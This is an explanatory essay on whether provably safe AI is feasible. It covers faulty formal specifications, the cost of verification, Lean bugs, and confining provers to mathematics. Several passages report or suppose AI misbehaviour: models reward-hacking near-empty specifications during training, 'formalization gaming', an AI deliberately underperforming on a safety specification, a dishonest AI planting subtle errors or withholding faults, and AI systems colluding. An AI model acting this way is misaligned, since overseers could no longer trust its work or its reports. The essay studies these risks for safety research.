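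A safety engineer with an unusual requirement could run into the same problem. Suppose a grid operator wants a line to stay below 80 megawatts because of a damaged joint that isn't in any manual. An AI that has read thousands of grid specifications might instead write the line's rated capacity of 100 megawatts, and a reviewer who didn't know about the joint would find nothing odd.

None of these studies tests formal statements about cells, economies or ecosystems. Researchers can grade a specification for a sorting program because they know what a sorted list looks like. When experts disagree about the right formal statement, it is hard even to measure how often an AI gets it wrong.

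### Statements that demand nothing

Some faulty statements are easy to prove because they require almost nothing. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set reaches a maximum. This means that there is some *x* such that, for every *y*, *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*). If a translator swaps the order, the statement becomes that for every *y* there is some *x* with *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*). This is true of any function, because *x* can be *y*.

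The same swap could disable the toy grid's gatekeeper. Operators set the distant plant in advance, so one setting has to work for every level of demand in the forecast. Suppose the forecast runs from 90 to 180 megawatts. At a demand of 90, the distant plant must produce no more than 90. At 180, it must produce 100, because the local plant can add only 80. No single setting works for both, but for every level of demand there is *some* setting that works, so any plan satisfies a specification with the order swapped.

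A specification can also fail through its conditions. In general it requires that, for every input *x*,

*P*(*x*) ⇒ *Q*(*x*, *C*(*x*))

where *P* describes the inputs that the program *C* must handle and *Q* describes the correct outputs. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, constructed a specification whose *Q* passed every test but whose *P* accepted none of the required inputs. If *P* is never true, every program meets the specification, including one that does nothing. Lean's type checker doesn't catch this, since it confirms only that a statement is well formed. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) notes that audits of existing formal statements have found missing and added conditions that compiling them did not reveal.

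Training can push a model toward statements like these. *SpecRL* (2026) trains models to write specifications for existing programs and rewards them when the verifier succeeds. A specification that requires nothing always verifies, so it can score higher than a serious attempt that fails. The designers therefore give no reward for obviously empty specifications, such as one that requires only "true". Nearly empty ones are harder to exclude. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes an experiment in which one task's specification required only that the answer not be negative, so the model in training could earn the full reward with a program that always returned the same number.

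The reward led that model to the loophole, so no intent to deceive was needed. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) defines "formalization gaming" by its results, regardless of intent. An unfaithful translation counts as gaming if its errors allow a proof that a faithful translation would not. A model can do this by inventing an assumption, omitting one, or writing contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. An error that makes the proof fail counts as a lack of skill.

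This definition suggests a way to look for distortion without knowing an AI's intentions. Ordinary mistakes in a world model should sometimes block good plans and sometimes admit bad ones. If nearly all of an AI's mistakes help the plans that it or a similar system later proposes, something is selecting for them. But this test needs many known mistakes, so it could miss a careful saboteur that makes only one.

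An AI might also do a safety task badly on purpose without telling anyone. For example, a model with ethical doubts about a request to write a safety specification could put in less effort and leave out requirements it was able to find, and the result would look like an ordinary oversight.

Developers might try to prevent this by punishing any sign of it in the model's reasoning, but that may only teach the model to hide such reasoning. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* therefore audits the model's submitted work instead of its reasoning, and lets the audit overrule the verifier.

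### World models written as code

AI-written world models are at an earlier stage. Ammann cites WorldCoder, a 2024 agent by Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis, as a sign that AI can help with modeling. WorldCoder explores small simulated worlds, writes a Python program that predicts the effect of each action, and revises the program when a prediction fails. The system in the more recent *Algebraic World Model* also works in small puzzle worlds.

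These systems have an advantage over a neural network that predicts the future, because people can read the program. Dalrymple and colleagues expect programs written by language models to be readable by default if the models were trained on human-written code. They consider accuracy the harder problem.

A guarantee needs a sound overapproximation, not just an accurate model, and WorldCoder is not designed to produce one. It searches for a program that fits its experience and in which some plan earns a reward, which leads it to try that plan. This optimism is useful for exploring a game, but a gatekeeper needs a model that treats untried actions as potentially dangerous.

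Testing predictions against data catches only the errors that the data can reveal. Suppose an AI learns the toy grid's behavior from records of one winter and writes that the line can carry 100 megawatts. Its predictions all match the records, but in a heat wave the line can carry only 95. An engineer who knows that hot lines carry less would add the missing rule, and an honest AI with the same knowledge might too. A dishonest AI could leave the rule out on purpose. Its model would still match the records and would be wrong only in the situation that its plan exploits.

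### Checking the author's work

Proponents do not want people to accept whatever an AI writes. Ammann says human experts should remain the authors, because fully automating world modeling would expose people to an AI's mistakes and to scheming. AI assistants would suggest changes and look for surprising consequences of a draft. Ideally, people could audit the entire result.

Counterexamples are the most trustworthy form of this help. If an assistant reports that a specification allows a blackout at a demand of 155 megawatts, an engineer can check the case directly, whatever the assistant's motives. If the assistant reports no fault, that is much weaker evidence. There may be no fault, or the assistant may not have looked hard enough, or it may have found one and withheld it. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Codex to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that their tests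 had shown to be wrong.

Some checks don't depend on an AI's honesty. To rule out contradictory assumptions, people can require an example that satisfies all of them at once. Similarly, Sosso and colleagues recommend requiring at least one working program that provably meets each program specification. The check for mathematics problems with two provable answers also produces evidence that anyone can verify. Two judges had called 17 of the flagged statements faithful, but both changed their verdicts when told that two answers had passed. These checks catch empty and contradictory statements, but not a sensible-looking statement with one important condition missing.

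Comparing independent drafts can find some of those faults. Two AI systems write the same specification separately, and a prover searches for a case where the drafts disagree. People then judge only the disputed cases. The CLEVER audit suggests this can work. Claude's runs, together with the researchers' inspection of them, identified faults in 81 exercises, 80 in the specification and one in a supporting definition. GPT-5.4 independently found fault with CLEVER's own material in 76 of these, and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, did so in 62. They disputed only eight of the exercises whose specifications were sound.

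Agreement between two specifications is harder to interpret than disagreement. In a few cases, an agent proved its own specification equivalent to a flawed human one because both contained the same mistake, or because no program could satisfy either. Two authors who each get 5% of statements wrong will both be wrong on only 0.25% if their errors are independent, but on at least 2.5% if half of each author's errors have a shared cause, such as similar training data. A sharp left turn could affect both systems at once, and Dalrymple expects two superintelligent systems to collude even without one.

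Another reply is to use assistants too limited to be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that learns only mathematics and computer science and acts only by adding theorems to a library. It would know little about the world and have few opportunities to seek power in it. This suits a prover, but an assistant needs broader knowledge the more it contributes to the world model or the specification. One that helps model a chemical plant has to know chemistry, and one that drafts rules against harm has to know what harms people.

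### How far human audit stretches

Human auditors have to catch everything the other checks miss. Suppose a world model contains 100,000 statements, each about as complex as a CLEVER specification. At 15 minutes per statement, reviewing them would take 25,000 hours, or about 15 people working for a year. That is affordable for a national power grid, especially since many AI systems can share the model once people have checked it.

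Thoroughness is a bigger problem than cost. CLEVER's specifications received that much review, and about half of them were still flawed. If an AI gets 1% of the 100,000 statements wrong and reviewers catch nine in ten of those errors, a hundred will remain. Most may be harmless, but a capable planner searching for plans that do well in the model may come across the others. Checking a random 5% of the statements would save time and give a good estimate of how often the AI makes ordinary mistakes, but a single planted error would have a 95% chance of falling outside the sample.

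Reviewing statements one at a time also doesn't show whether they fit together, just as a person can read every line of a large program and still be surprised by what it does. Two assumptions can each look reasonable and still contradict each other, or together leave out the only way something could go wrong.

ARIA funds research on tools for this work. In its current plan, Ammann describes software that would show auditors edge cases and hidden assumptions, point them to the most important decisions, and record where each choice came from. The aim is to let a small team steer and audit a much larger group of AI agents. But if auditors rely on AI to choose what they look at, an untrustworthy AI can steer them away from its errors. The tools help most when trusted software selects the cases by fixed rules.

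Better tools cannot help if the world model uses concepts that no human understands. Dalrymple would discard the parts that use them, but the verifier would then reject more good plans. As AI learns more that people can't follow, developers will be increasingly tempted to keep those parts.

### Whether the help comes too late

In his 2024 critique, Dickson accepted that AI would help find proofs. He saw much less evidence that it would help with modeling and specification, where he thought the greatest difficulties lay. Experts have spent millions of hours on physics, biology and brain mapping without producing the models that a proof about human harm would need. Dickson took artificial general intelligence to mean AI with roughly the ability of a human expert, so he doubted that even several orders of magnitude more such experts would be enough. If only a superintelligent AI can write the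 models, they will not be ready before the danger they were meant to contain arrives.

Dickson's doubts about specification look weaker now. AI has gone from getting about half of VERINA's specifications right to nearly nine in ten, and it wrote better specifications for CLEVER than people did. His doubts about modeling hold up better, because success in puzzle worlds is weak evidence that AI can model cells or economies. Ammann expects modeling assistants to follow the path of coding assistants, which became very useful long before anyone had built a superintelligence. This is plausible in fields where the science is settled and only needs to be written down, but Dickson's hardest examples need science that nobody has.

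The AI that helps write a world model need not be the AI whose plans the gatekeeper checks. Engineers could finish the grid's world model with help from a weaker system whose behavior they have tested at its own level of ability, then keep it unchanged when a later planner became far more capable. They would be trusting the weaker system's trained disposition only as it was before any sharp left turn, and they could spend years examining what it had produced. That is much safer than trusting the planner's own values, although the world model still has to hold up against a planner that is better at finding its flaws than the system that helped write it.

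This doesn't work if only the more capable system has the insight needed to write the model. People could check its description of the world as far as they understood it. Beyond that, they would depend on the system being honest after its capabilities jumped.

ARIA concedes part of the objection in its current plan. Listing the program's open questions in May 2026, Ammann wrote that the approach assumes AI can greatly speed up formal work without anyone having to trust it blindly, but that how much AI can help "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". The program therefore monitors whether alignment methods keep generalizing as capabilities advance, and asks whether it should assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

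Provable safety was supposed to make the answers to those questions matter less. They matter little for a planner when people wrote, or fully understood and checked, the gatekeeper's world model and specification. But they matter a great deal for an AI that helps write either one, because if people accept any part they can't check, the guarantee depends on that AI's alignment having generalized.

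## Does checking become harder faster than AI becomes more capable?

A guarantee requires finding a proof, checking it with a program, and having people audit its assumptions. If the guarantee is about a neural network and not just its outputs, the verifier also has to analyze the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. AI has made proofs much easier to find, but this doesn't automatically make the other steps easier.

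The difficulty of checking also depends on how strong the guarantee has to be. Guaranteed-safe AI needs at least level 8 on the scale that Dalrymple and colleagues use for verifiers. A level 6 verifier is not enough because it would cover every input only if it ran forever, and after a day nobody can say how much it has missed. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that such guarantees took a great deal of highly specialized work even for fairly simple properties of software.

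### From 25 person-years to 11 days

The best-known example of that work is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what all other programs can do. In 2009 its developers announced a proof that its C code does what its specification requires. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covers 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. People wrote the proof by hand, and it is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of verified code. Designing, documenting, building and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, including research and new tools.

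That comes to 300 verified lines per person-year. At that rate, a program of 10 million lines would take more than 33,000 person-years. The real figure would probably be higher because, as Ammann notes in ARIA's current plan, proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size.

AI first reduced the work of proving code correct for short programs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and tested whether language models could write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. This is vericoding, whereas in vibe coding a model writes code from an informal request and nobody proves anything about it. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the Dafny language, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus leave much of the reasoning to an automatic solver, while Lean requires a more explicit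 proof.

In an older, easier test, the program already exists and the model only has to supply hints for Dafny's solver. Bursuc and colleagues report that success on this test rose from 68% to 96% in a year, though the 96% counts a task as solved if any of the models solved it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* reports that the best single model reached about 89%.

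Lean soon became much easier for AI models. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 423 of the Lean tasks from the vericoding benchmark. Under nearly the original rules, it solved 24.6%, barely more than the 22.5% that GPT-5 had solved. When it could reason before answering, search Lean's library and build on its failed attempts, it solved 60.3% within ten calls to the model, at about 15 cents per task, and 95.0% within fifty. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the model more time and better tools.

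These tasks are short, and scores have been lower on harder ones. In *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3% of 77 classical algorithms in Dafny. A verified program may also be useless. The system in *AxDafny* (2026) proved its programs correct for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty contest problems, but only six of those programs passed the contest's tests. Two used too much memory and 44 were too slow, perhaps partly because the researchers had translated them into Python to run them. The proofs were still valid because they did not cover running time.

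Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) tests whether models can write Lean proofs for 100 advanced undergraduate and graduate mathematics problems, given formal statements written by experts. By late October, four systems had solved all 100. One of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5, took less than six minutes and 56 cents per problem on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February, solved 26.

The average includes some expensive cases. AlephProver, a specialized system, solved 99 of the problems with a limit of $75 on each. It failed four times at that limit on the remaining problem, from algebraic geometry, but solved it for $113 after Vals AI raised the limit to $500. A gatekeeper with a fixed $75 budget would have rejected that proof's conclusion even though it was true.

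Much larger proofs are now possible too. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how Claude agents wrote a complete machine-checked proof in eleven days in August 2026. The proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, 65 times as many lines as the seL4 proof. People sometimes suggested priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. In October, the company Axiom Math used AI agents to formalize the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long.

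Both projects started from arguments that mathematicians had already published. Nobody will have published a proof that a new power grid plan is safe, so an AI would have to devise the argument as well as write it down. But most safety arguments need much less ingenuity than the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. For systems that people can model and specify, finding proofs is unlikely to remain the main obstacle.

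### The time it takes to check

Building and checking the Fermat proof from scratch takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 processor cores, about 1/45 of the time the agents needed to find it. A checker's running time depends on the length of the proof and the calculations in it, not on how capable the prover was.

A six-hour check is acceptable for a theorem or a chip design, but not for a power grid that needs a new plan every five minutes. Engineers can often avoid the delay by doing the slow part in advance. In the toy grid, they can prove once that every setting of the distant plant from 80 to 100 megawatts is safe while demand stays within the forecast. After that, checking a plan takes two comparisons, one with each end of the range. They need a new proof only when the forecast or the grid changes.

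A more capable AI can also make checking easier by finding shorter proofs. Suppose the claim is that 21 people can't each have their own chair if there are only 20 chairs. A proof that goes through the possibilities one at a time has to consider 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways of seating the first 20 people, while one that compares the two numbers takes one line. But for some true statements, even the shortest proof is too long for any computer to check.

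### Verifying the weights

Proofs about the weights of a large neural network are much harder. In a common design, each artificial neuron computes a weighted sum *z* of its inputs and outputs ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*), so it is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs *z*. If we know which neurons are on, the network is a linear function, and a computer can quickly find its largest output. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible patterns of on and off.

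Clever methods can rule out most of these patterns in groups, which is how Guy Katz and colleagues verified the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 neurons each. In 2017 they also proved that deciding whether some input makes a ReLU network violate a given property is NP-complete, so no method is likely to be fast for every network. A violating input is easy to check once found, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

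One way to see this is to build a network that contains a logic puzzle. In the puzzle, called 3-SAT, each variable is true or false, and each of many clauses requires at least one of three conditions to hold, such as "*x* is true, or *y* is true, or *z* is false". The question is whether any assignment satisfies all the clauses. Let the network's inputs be numbers between 0 and 1. For each variable *x*, the network computes

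ReLU(2*x* − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2*x*)

which reaches 1 only if *x* is exactly 0 (false) or 1 (true). For the example clause, it computes

1 − ReLU(1 − (*x* + *y* + (1 − *z*)))

which is 1 if at least one of the conditions holds and 0 if none does. The network's output is the sum of all these terms. With *k* variables and *m* clauses, the output can reach *k* + *m* only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could quickly decide whether any such network's output always stays below *k* + *m* could therefore quickly solve any 3-SAT puzzle.

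NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many real networks are easier to check. Newer tools have verified image classifiers with millions of parameters, but usually only for a narrow property, such as a particular picture keeping its label when it is altered very slightly. Such small changes leave most neurons in the same on or off state, so few patterns remain to check. This shortcut isn't available for a claim about everything a network might do.

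In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, the Anthropic engineer who bet against the provable lock, argued that model weights are "completely intractable to reason about". Even a small language model with a few billion parameters is far larger than anything the tools can usefully verify. He added that conclusions about a model are irrelevant if they treat the computer's rounded numbers as exact. For example, in standard 64-bit arithmetic, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ comes out as 0 because the computer rounds away the 1. A proof about the real network has to account for such errors in billions of operations.

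Hatfield-Dodds is probably right about the weights of leading models. But most designs in this family check the planner's outputs, so the size of its network doesn't make verification harder. The objection does apply to designs that put a large network in direct control of a machine without a shield or a gatekeeper.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A recent result in theoretical computer science might seem to change this. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that solving 3-SAT with *n* variables takes at least about 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some constant *c* above zero. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it by finding algorithms whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*.

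The refutation removes a reason for pessimism. Many proofs that other problems must take exponential time relied on the hypothesis, so they no longer establish this. Verifiers often translate what they are checking into problems like 3-SAT, so better algorithms for those problems may eventually help them.

But a running time can grow more slowly than 2ᶜⁿ and still be impractical. Suppose an algorithm took 2^√*n* steps. A puzzle with 10,000 variables would need 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ steps, which would take a computer that does a billion steps per second about 40 trillion years. A puzzle with a trillion variables would need 2^1,000,000 steps. It is still unknown whether NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time, the usual standard for a fast algorithm. The refutation also has little effect on everyday verification, because solvers already handled many large practical puzzles quickly when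 researchers still believed the hypothesis. It does not affect whether a world model is accurate or a specification is complete.

### Programs that no checker can decide

For some questions about programs, extra computing power doesn't help. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends this to every nontrivial property of what a program computes. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied the same reasoning to safety in "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained".

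*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, explains the argument that superintelligence cannot be contained. Take any program *P*, and write a new program that runs *P* and then does something unsafe. The new program does the unsafe thing only if *P* stops. A checker that could always tell whether a program is unsafe could therefore always tell whether *P* stops, which is impossible.

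CSER replies that engineers don't have to judge arbitrary programs, only particular ones, which they can write so that the proof is easy. For example, a programmer who can't show that a loop ever ends can add a counter that stops it after a million passes. The program might then quit without an answer, but it certainly stops. A gatekeeper can also require a proof certificate with every program. It will reject some safe programs that lack one, but it never has to decide a case that nobody can prove.

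Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply by assuming that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs as part of its work. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That answer was easier to defend in 2021, before AI agents routinely wrote and ran their own code. But the gatekeeper's rule can cover that code too if it requires a separate certificate for each program the agent runs outside its container.

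Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove a newer result that sounds just as damaging. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, they show that no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at once. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know", and trusted if people assume it is safe. A system is an AGI if it has at least some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

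In the simplest version of the proof, *A* is a system that judges whether programs always stop, and *A* itself always gives an answer. The problem for it is a program *G* that does the following:

1. Run *A* on the code of *G*.
2. If *A* answers that *G* always stops, loop forever.
3. Otherwise, stop.

If *A* answered that *G* always stops, *G* would loop forever and *A* would be wrong. If *A* is safe, it therefore never gives that answer, so *G* stops. Anyone who trusts *A* can follow this reasoning and conclude that *G* stops, but *A* can't give that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and for systems that give calibrated probabilities instead of definite answers.

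A gatekeeper can still be built despite the theorem, because it is allowed to say "don't know" and block the plan. *G* is a program built to defeat one particular judge, and it has no use in running a power grid. The definition of AGI is also very demanding, since a single such failure disqualifies a system. Panigrahy and Sharan say that their result doesn't rule out combining the three under looser definitions that would still be useful in practice.

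Human reasoning has no special power here either. People can prove that *G* stops only because they assume that *A* is safe. A second verifier with that assumption as an extra axiom could also prove that *G* stops, but someone could then write a program that defeats the second verifier in the same way.

### Longer plans

These theorems leave open the more practical question of how quickly checking becomes harder as AI systems propose longer plans in more detailed world models. That depends mostly on whether the proof can avoid going through the possibilities one by one.

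Suppose demand in the toy grid can rise, fall or stay the same every five minutes. A day has 288 steps, so a plan for the whole day would have to be checked against 3²⁸⁸ ≈ 10¹³⁷ possible sequences, which no computer could do one by one. But if engineers can show that each of the three changes takes the grid from any safe state to another safe state, then induction covers all the sequences, and the proof would be no longer for a year than for a day.

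This works because the grid does the same thing at every step. A plan to build a factory, however, goes through many different stages, and each needs its own description of what counts as safe. The proof must also show that each stage ends in a condition from which the next can safely begin. The length of the proof then grows with the number of stages, which is manageable, unless events in one stage affect what is safe in many later ones.

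### Thirty neighborhoods

Adding detail to the world model can make checking harder than lengthening the plan does. Suppose the town in the toy grid has 30 neighborhoods, each at one of ten levels of demand. Together they have 10³⁰ possible states, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 32 trillion years. Engineers call this state-space explosion. *Verification and seL4* (Heiser, 2019) lists it as a weakness of model checking, which explores a system's states automatically. Theorem proving can handle even infinitely many states. Heiser's slides describe it as "very labour-intensive", but AI is now removing much of that labor.

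Composition avoids the explosion by proving something about each part and then combining the results. Suppose each neighborhood has a controller meant to keep its demand at or below 5 megawatts, whatever the other neighborhoods do. Checking the 30 controllers takes ten cases each, or 300 in total. If they all pass, one multiplication shows that the town never needs more than 30 × 5 = 150 megawatts, which is within the 160 the operators planned for.

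The 5-megawatt limit is an interface specification, which the rest of the proof can use without analyzing what happens inside each neighborhood. Engineers have to choose such limits carefully. Suppose half the neighborhoods use up to 6 megawatts by day and 4 at night, and the other half do the opposite. The town still never needs more than 150 megawatts. But if the interface gives only each neighborhood's overall maximum, the proof has to allow for 30 × 6 = 180, and the verifier will reject safe plans. Separate limits for day and night bring the total back to 15 × 6 + 15 × 4 = 150, but raise the number of cases from 300 to 600.

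Promises can also depend on each other. Each controller may keep demand low only if the voltage is normal, and the voltage may stay normal only if every controller keeps demand low. A proof can still work if normal voltage now guarantees low demand at the next step, and low demand then keeps the voltage normal for the step after that. If the grid starts out normal, induction extends these guarantees to all later steps. But if each promise relies on the other at the same moment, the argument is circular.

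The Fermat proof shows how far this method can go when the interfaces are exact. Anthropic reports that the agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project and stopped working together well. They succeeded on a platform that divided the theorem into a network of smaller statements, where an agent could prove one statement by relying on others not yet proved. Other agents usually checked first that a statement was true and caught several false ones early. Afterward, the team rebuilt everything as a single project to check that the pieces fit together.

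Every interface in that project was a mathematical statement. AI systems often have parts for which nobody can write one, such as a car's pedestrian detector. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the challenge as verifying a system part by part when some parts have no specification. They point to methods by Sanjit Seshia and colleagues that automatically divide a system into components and infer the guarantees between them. These methods have made some analyses more manageable, but an inferred guarantee about a camera is useful only if the camera software meets it.

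Some systems also don't divide neatly into independent parts. If any neighborhood can affect any other in its own way, checking the pairs takes 435 × 100 = 43,500 cases, which is still easy. But checking pairs will miss a danger that arises only from a particular combination of all 30. Economies and ecosystems may contain many such dangers, and no choice of interface will remove them.

Greater capability can make checking harder or easier. An AI that looks for the cheapest way to run the grid may find savings in letting neighborhoods share spare capacity in complicated ways, which destroys the independence that made the proof short. Engineers can prevent this by accepting only plans that respect the interfaces, and the AI can then use its ability to find good plans that are also easy to check. Checking doesn't have to become harder faster than AI becomes more capable if people design the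 system and are willing to give up those savings, but it may well do so for systems that people didn't design.

### Auditing the assumptions

Even when a check is correct and takes little work, it only shows that a conclusion follows from the assumptions, and some of those are easy to overlook. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a few lines of Lean that appear to prove the theorem. The security company found the bug this relies on while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. When a program tried to extract a tiny piece of text from an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the entire original. These results contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

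Lean's kernel, the small program at the center of the checker, had no fault. The false proof used an optional feature that lets a proof rely on compiled code, so people must also trust the compiler. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and the list for this one showed an extra entry. Lean's developers merged a fix for part of the problem about three hours after the report and the rest within five days. A gatekeeper can't assume such a delay is harmless, because a capable AI might find the bug first.

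Designers can protect against this by allowing only a few standard axioms and using several independent checkers. Anthropic did both for the Fermat proof. The build fails if the theorem depends on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate version of the kernel, written in another programming language, also accepted the proof. ProofBench accepts proofs that rely on compiled code, which is reasonable for a test of mathematical ability but would be too lax for a gatekeeper.

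Some assumptions remain no matter how many checkers people use. The seL4 project still tests its kernel, partly because the proof assumes some of the code is correct. The original proof left out 1,200 lines of startup code and 600 lines of assembly code.

How much people have to read also depends on what is being proved. A mathematician can confirm in a minute that the one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is correct, then ignore the 13 million lines that prove it. To check a proof about a power grid, people would have to audit the whole world model, which doesn't get any shorter as AI gets better at proving things.

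People also have to repeat part of the audit whenever the system changes. When Anthropic updated Lean and its library after finishing the Fermat proof, 26% of the proof files changed and 19% needed individual repairs. AI can make such repairs without much human attention because the theorem stays the same. But a change to the grid alters the assumptions, so people have to review them. If 5% of a 100,000-statement world model changes each year, people will have to read 5,000 statements. At 15 minutes each, that takes 1,250 hours, even if AI can redo all the proofs overnight.

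## Would it be enough to confine powerful AI to code, mathematics and hardware?

An audit is short when little of the world has to be described. A theorem needs no world model, because it holds in every possible world. For a program, the model only has to describe the programming language, the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. A chip requires a more detailed model, but people designed the chip and know what each part is for. In all three fields, a small checker can determine whether the work meets its specification, whoever produced it.

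Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that translates old programs from the language C into Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. The specification requires the new program *R* to be free of certain kinds of vulnerability and to match the old program *C* on every permitted input *x*:

*R*(*x*) = *C*(*x*)

The old program supplies most of the specification, so nobody has to define harm. But requiring the new program to match the old one can conflict with requiring it to be memory-safe. If a 300-character name makes the old program overwrite its own memory, an exact translation would have the same flaw. Engineers have to exempt such inputs from the matching requirement and decide separately how the new program should handle them. The translation also keeps any mistake in what the old program was written to do, such as applying a wrong tax rate.

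For hardware, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest AI chips that provably work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. Verifying these chips requires a larger world model than verifying a translated program, because a chip can determine its location only from signals that someone might fake.

### Learning, output and use

Confining an AI to these fields could mean restricting what it learns, what it may output, or what people do with its output.

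An AI trained only on mathematics has no information about viruses, or about operators it could deceive. However, people might still use a program it writes to run a power station.

Restricting an AI's output works even if the AI has read the whole internet. Developers could let a general model submit only formal proofs to a checker, and show people only the checker's verdict. The model could then make little use of its knowledge of human psychology, provided nothing else left the computer. Programs are riskier than proofs because they act when someone runs them.

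Confining an AI to these fields and checking its output doesn't control how people use the results, and even a true theorem can be dangerous. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. An AI that produced only mathematics might find a fast factoring method and prove it correct, and anyone who read it could break that encryption. A better algorithm for training neural networks would also pass every check, and it would help people build AI systems with no gatekeeper. Preventing such uses takes laws and secrecy.

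### A prover that knows only mathematics

The prover that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, which would read only mathematics and computer science and could only add theorems to a library, combines limits on training and output. They outline how developers might train it:

1. An existing AI system indexes the mathematical and computer science literature.
2. Language models extract definitions and statements from the literature and translate them into formal language.
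3. The prover tries to prove the translated statements, sometimes with the help of the original informal proofs.
4. The developers train the prover on the proofs that the checker accepts. If a proved statement is also as useful in later proofs as the informal original, they treat the translation as correct and train the translator on it.

They think such a system could automate much of the work of verification at close to expert level without becoming a serious danger itself.

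Keeping the prover ignorant would be difficult, though. The plan assumes that the prover is a large language model, and developers usually train these on general text. To keep it ignorant, they would have to train one from scratch on a much smaller collection of text. Texts on mathematics and computer science also contain a good deal about the world. Applied mathematicians model epidemics and markets, and computer scientists write about phishing, network attacks and ways to monitor AI. A prover trained on all of this would know more about the kind of machine that confined it than about anything else. Developers could leave out the papers on security, but the prover would then be less useful for verifying secure software.

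The strongest provers of 2026 are not limited to code, mathematics and hardware. Claude, a general model, wrote the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and solved every problem on ProofBench. Ammann (2026) reports in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that the AI behind lean-zip, a verified compression program, was also general-purpose and had no special training in theorem proving. AlephProver, a specialized system, eventually solved every ProofBench problem too, but a system that specializes in proofs may still know about other subjects.

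A narrow prover somewhat weaker than the best provers could still be good enough for safety work, since few safety proofs are as hard as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The prover's limited knowledge also matters less when the checker works, so restricting its training is mainly a second defense in case the AI finds a way around the gatekeeper.

### Does mathematical skill stay in mathematics?

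That second defense fails if training on mathematics makes an AI capable in other fields, as Soares expects it will. Researchers have tested a milder version of this idea by training general models on mathematics alone and measuring their other skills.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, used Qwen3-14B-Base, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. They trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for correct answers to mathematics problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated this with the same model and with Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model. The scores below are percentages before and after the training:

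| Skill tested | Qwen, Huan and colleagues | Qwen, Cheng and colleagues | Gemma, Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Programming | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Planning | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 → 40.2 | 36.1 → 37.0 | 39.2 → 38.7 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

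The jump in planning from 10.7 to 65.4 is probably misleading. The same untrained model scored 54.3 in the later study, so most of the difference seems to come from how the researchers ran the test. A gain of about 12 points is more believable.

In both studies, Qwen became better at science, programming and planning without training on them. Gemma got slightly worse at most of these skills. On a test of using software tools, however, Gemma's score rose from 43.3 to 52.6, while Qwen's fell from 30.9 to 22.7. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training, its planning score rose further, from 66.1 to 72.1. Qwen's planning therefore improved most when it trained on both mathematics and code, the subjects a confined prover would study.

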